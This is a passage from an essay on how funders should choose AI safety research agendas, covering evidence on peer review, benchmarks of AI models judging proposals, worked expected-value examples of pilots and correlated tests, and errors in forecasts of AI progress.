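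### Reviewers and the managers who overrule them

Much of the evidence on reviewers comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of experts score proposals for medical research. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) summarises the dispute over how well those scores predict a grant's results. Li and Agha (2015) studied nearly 30 years of NIH R01 grants and found that the scores explained some of the variation in how many publications and citations each grant produced. Fang and co-authors (2016) reanalysed the same data and found that the scores predicted results only at the very top of the ranking. A third group studied one NIH institute and found no link between scores and results after adjusting for grant size.

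These results can all be roughly right if reviewers can recognise an outstanding proposal but can't rank the rest. The studies are also limited because they count papers and citations, and have no results from rejected projects to compare.

ARPA-E collects outside reviews of proposals but lets its programme directors ignore them. Goldstein and Kearney obtained the scores of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, most of which had two to four reviews. They worked out which proposals each programme would have funded if it had chosen those with the highest average scores. Of 165 finished projects, 55% would not have been funded under that rule. If the directors had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 69%, so they gave the scores some weight, but not much.

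When two proposals had the same average score, the directors were more likely to fund the one whose reviewers disagreed more. A high score from one reviewer improved a proposal's chances, and a low score from another did not measurably reduce them.

Projects that the directors funded despite low scores did as well as the others on publications, patents and signs of commercial interest. The directors may have spotted good ideas that the reviewers missed. Or the scores may have contained so little information that ignoring them did no harm, in which case the directors deserve no particular credit. The data don't show which explanation is right, and five years is a short time to judge energy research that aims to be transformational.

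A mediocre average score is a poor reason to refuse a small pilot that one well-informed reviewer strongly supports. Scaling costs far more, so it should require more than one strong supporter.

### Ten researchers and 135 safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is the first benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

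At first the researchers barely agreed. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, the researchers in the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues used the recorded discussions to find out why. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new models. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal. The schedule allowed 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, so some misreading was likely.

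Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. The benchmark keeps only those judgements for which the researcher also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the judgement on a pair 77% of the time.

A funder shouldn't expect 77% agreement from its own reviewers, because the benchmark leaves out the hard cases. For ordinary proposals read quickly by reviewers working alone, 53% is probably a better guide. Real proposals may vary more in quality than the 135 proposals from the same model did, which would make agreement easier. Simple ways to improve reviews are to give reviewers enough time, let them debate the proposals, and ask how confident they are.

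The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%. Even this is too narrow, since the formula assumes 92 independent pairs and these come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If 19 models had preferences unrelated to the experts' and to one another's, the luckiest would score about 60% on average. Some evidence suggests more than luck, since Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer and showed a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time. But greater general capability evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will be better at this task, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the leading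 models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did poorly when both proposals answered the same question, which matters to funders. Baig and colleagues report that it matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall figure was 60%, so it must have matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. The models seem to have favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to. A funder who used a model to screen replies to a call for proposals would risk the same mistake, and applicants would soon learn to repeat the wording of the call.

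Matching experts is also different from being right. Suppose the experts' labels are correct 70% of the time (an invented figure, since the real one is unknown). A judge who was always right would then match 70% of the labels and score below the human researchers' 77%. The benchmark can show that a model shares the experts' taste, which would be useful for saving the experts' time. To find out whether that taste is good, someone would have to fund proposals from both ends of the ranking and compare the results some years later.

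### Choosing the question and designing the study

Models do much better once someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems typical of work at leading AI companies. The model or expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, which needed 2.3 times as much computing power to reach the same result, though with only eight tasks the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

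Political science shows a similar split. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had but mostly failed to pick better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a test that needs no reviewers. They gave models the research literature as it stood in 2025, asked for proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that researchers took but were far behind on concrete approaches. This difficulty differs somewhat from the one in the other two studies. Publications also show what researchers chose to do, which may not have been what they should have done.

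This evidence roughly fits a forecast made before any of it appeared. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (March 2026) sorted alignment work by how soon AI would take it over. He expected well-specified experiments to come first, within 6 to 12 months. Turning a vague worry into a precise question would come much later, and deciding which directions matter would probably come last. He expected no substantial automation of that judgement within 18 months, and advised funders to shift their main spending from people who carry out experiments to people who are good at choosing them.

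Africa gave his own view, based partly on private conversations, and had low confidence in some of his recommendations. His advice depends on funders being able to tell who has good judgement, which the 53% agreement makes doubtful. A record of someone's written predictions would be better evidence of good judgement than their reputation.

For now, a funder could reasonably use models to improve a pilot's design and look for flaws in it, while leaving the starting probability to people. They will often disagree, so the decision should still make sense if their estimate is wrong.

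### A decision with numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agenda has a 10% chance of working. Scaling it costs 20, in any unit of money, and success is worth 100. The funder can first run a pilot that costs 1.

Scaling at once brings in 0.10 × 100 = 10 on average and costs 20, so it loses 10.

Now suppose that 80% of the agendas that would work pass the pilot, and so do 30% of those that wouldn't. The funder scales only those that pass.

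1. The agenda works and passes with probability 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08.
2. It would fail but passes anyway with probability 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27.
3. The funder therefore pays for scaling with probability 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.35, and expects to spend 1 + 0.35 × 20 = 8.
4. The expected benefit is 0.08 × 100 = 8, so the funder breaks even.

Passing the pilot raises the chance of success from 10% to 23% (0.08/0.35). Scaling breaks even at a 20% chance (20/100), so a pass only narrowly justifies it, and the cost of the pilot uses up the gain.

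The pilot can improve in two ways. It can let fewer bad agendas through, or it can stop rejecting good ones.

| Pilot | Good agendas that pass | Bad agendas that pass | Expected benefit | Expected spending | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Basic | 80% | 30% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Fewer false passes | 80% | 10% | 8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| No missed successes | 100% | 30% | 10 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

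Both changes are improvements of 20 percentage points, but cutting false passes is worth more than twice as much as raising true passes. Bad agendas outnumber good ones by nine to one, so lowering the false-pass rate by one point saves 0.90 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.18, while raising the true-pass rate by one point adds only 0.10 × 0.01 × (100 − 20) = 0.08.

Equal reductions in the chance that a bad agenda passes the pilot and the chance that a good one fails are equally valuable when the agenda's starting chance of being good is 20%. This is also the point at which scaling without a pilot would break even. The funder should focus on making the pilot hard to pass by luck if an agenda starts below 20%, and more on avoiding the rejection of a good agenda if it starts above.

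The experts' estimate also matters less when the pilot is strict. The table below gives the net result of running each pilot and scaling whatever passes.

| Chance that the agenda works | Basic pilot | Pilot with fewer false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.5 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.9 |

With the basic pilot, reviewers who can't tell a 5% agenda from a 15% one don't know whether the plan gains or loses money. With the stricter pilot, the plan gains money in all three cases, so the funder can proceed without resolving the reviewers' disagreement. Because reviewers agree so poorly, spending money on a stricter test will often do more good than spending it on a larger panel.

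A value of 100 may be much too low for preventing a catastrophe. If success is worth 1,000, scaling without a pilot gains 80 and the stricter pilot gains only 75.6, because it rejects one good agenda in five. A funder with unlimited money should then skip the pilot. But a funder with a budget of 200 could scale only ten agendas without a pilot, and would expect one success. With the stricter pilot, at an average cost of 4.4 per agenda, the same funder could try about 45 and expect 3.6 successes. This holds only if there are 45 agendas worth trying and a second success is as useful as the first.

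### A second test that repeats the first

A funder might add a second test, also costing 1, for agendas that pass the basic pilot. Suppose this test has the same pass rates, 80% for good agendas and 30% for bad ones. If the two tests are independent, the probability that an agenda is good and passes both is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.064, and the probability that it is bad and passes both is 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.081. Passing both raises the chance of success to 44%, and the whole plan has an expected gain of 2.15.

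The tests may overlap, though. If both measure whether a probe catches lies that researchers planted in a model, and planted lies share some quirk of style, a probe that detects only the quirk will pass both. So suppose that, among agendas that passed the first test, 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones pass the second.

| | Independent tests | Overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|
| Good agendas that pass both | 0.080 × 0.80 = 0.064 | 0.080 × 0.90 = 0.072 |
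| Bad agendas that pass both | 0.270 × 0.30 = 0.081 | 0.270 × 0.80 = 0.216 |
| Chance of success after both passes | 44% | 25% |
| Net result | 2.15 | 0.09 |

Each test alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.30, or 2.7. Multiplying the two ratios gives 7.1, which is correct only if the tests are independent. If they overlap, the funder needs the second test's likelihood ratio among agendas that have already passed the first test, which here is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. A funder who used 7.1 anyway would estimate a 44% chance when the true figure was 25%.

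Nobody will know these conditional rates exactly. Evaluators can instead ask how a worthless technique could pass the first test, and whether it would pass the second the same way. If it would, the money should go to a different kind of test, such as an attack by outsiders.

Three favourable reviews provide little more evidence than one if the reviewers have all read the same persuasive essay, because their opinions are not independent.

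### Agendas that fail together

A funder with several agendas also has to consider whether they depend on the same assumptions. Take five agendas, each with a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. But suppose all five depend on a model's deception showing up in its internal activity in a form that tools can read. Suppose also that this assumption has a 20% chance of being true and that, if it is, each agenda independently has a 50% chance of working. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.20 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 19%.

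A sixth agenda of the same kind would add only 0.3 percentage points to that 19%. An unrelated agenda with a 3% chance of working would add 2.4 points, about eight times as much. A funder who ranked agendas by their individual chances of working would still choose the sixth similar agenda, because its chance is 10%.

This is the best argument for putting some funding into unpopular or immature agendas, and it holds even if they are unlikely to succeed. But they must be likely to fail for different reasons from the rest, which the funder can check by writing down the main assumption behind each agenda. If most of the agendas rely on the same assumption, the portfolio is less varied than it looks.

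When many agendas share an assumption, testing it directly can be more useful than running another pilot of any one agenda, because one result changes the estimated chance of success for all of them.

### Deadlines, and how badly people have guessed them

The example so far assumes that success is worth 100 whenever it comes. An agenda is worth less if it is ready only after the systems it was meant for have arrived. Developers could still use the technique on later models, so suppose that a late success is worth 20. With a 50% chance of being late, a success is worth 60 on average, and the gain from the stricter pilot drops from 3.6 to 0.4. If the chance of being late is above about 56%, the gain becomes a loss.

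Pilots take time too. If a year's delay raises the chance of being late by 15 percentage points, it lowers the average value of a success by 0.15 × 80 = 12. The funder puts the chance of success at 8%, so the delay lowers the expected value by about 1, which is as much as the pilot costs. When the deadline is near, a quick pilot that is slightly less accurate can be the better choice.

All this requires a forecast of when the systems will arrive, and recent forecasts have been poor. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies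 were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people need | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
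| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

When Todd joined the forecasting panel in August 2025, he expected AI systems to solve nearly every FrontierMath problem by around 2030. A funder paying for a method to supervise such systems would have concluded from his forecast that the researchers had until then to develop it. They actually had 13 months, and Todd was more bullish than most of the panel.

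Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the old one. He also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores make a benchmark look further from being solved than it is.

The scores don't justify moving every deadline earlier. Todd expected much more revenue by the end of 2026 than now seems likely, and he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. The scores cover one period of fast progress, and Todd chose which forecasts to revisit. A deadline also depends on which system an agenda is for. An AI that proves theorems arrived decades ahead of the researchers' median guess, but a funder can't infer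 from that when companies will let AI systems run a power grid.

Faster AI progress can bring forward an agenda's completion as well as its deadline, because AI speeds up the research. If Africa is right, the speedup will be uneven. An agenda that is waiting for a thousand well-defined experiments could finish years early, while one that is still looking for the right question would gain much less. A funder can ask each team what it would do with a hundred tireless assistants, since a shorter deadline is less of a threat to a team that has a ready answer.

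Nobody can reliably predict when the relevant AI systems will arrive, so it is safer to work out the decision for two or three possible dates. If an agenda is worth scaling whether they arrive in two years or in eight, the forecast doesn't matter. If it is worth scaling only in the eight-year case, the funder is betting on slow progress and should say so in writing. Recent experience suggests that the funder should also value the agenda less because it depends on that bet.

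### How the decision goes wrong

*Rewriting milestones after the fact* makes a strict pilot lax. Suppose the funder uses the stricter pilot but lowers the bar for half of the agendas that miss it. True passes rise from 80% to 90%, but false passes rise from 10% to 55%, and the average gain of 3.6 becomes a loss of 3.7. A change to a target dated after the first disappointing results is a warning sign.

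If nearly every agenda passes, the test is probably too easy. With a 10% chance of success and the stricter pilot, about 17% of agendas should pass. If 14 out of 20 pass and the pilot really is that strict, around 86% of the agendas would have to be good, which is much less likely than the test being too easy. Funders should write down the pass rate they expect before the first review, since any rate can seem reasonable afterwards.

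*Funders who share one source of opinion* are harder to notice, because their agreement looks like confirmation. If a good agenda has a 50% chance of failing to impress any given judge, five funders with independent judges would all turn it down about 3% of the time. If all five relied on the same adviser, they would all turn it down 50% of the time. One sign of this problem is that no funder in the field has recently backed something the others had rejected, and another is that funders cite the same few people in their written reasons. Even TASTE, which handled disagreement very carefully, drew its ten researchers from two organisations. Funders can protect themselves by recording their own estimates before they compare notes, and by giving each programme officer a small budget to spend without anyone's approval.

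Funders can easily confuse cutting a project because it is slow with cutting it because it will finish too late. The second is sometimes right, but it requires estimates of when the work will finish and when the relevant AI systems will arrive. When funders are cutting projects just for being slow, their written reasons cite how long a project has taken but not a result it failed to produce. After several rounds, the only projects left in the portfolio are those expected to produce results within a year. Theoretical work is affected most. A funder could guard against this by setting aside a fixed share of the budget for work with no result due in the next two years, and comparing those projects only with one another.
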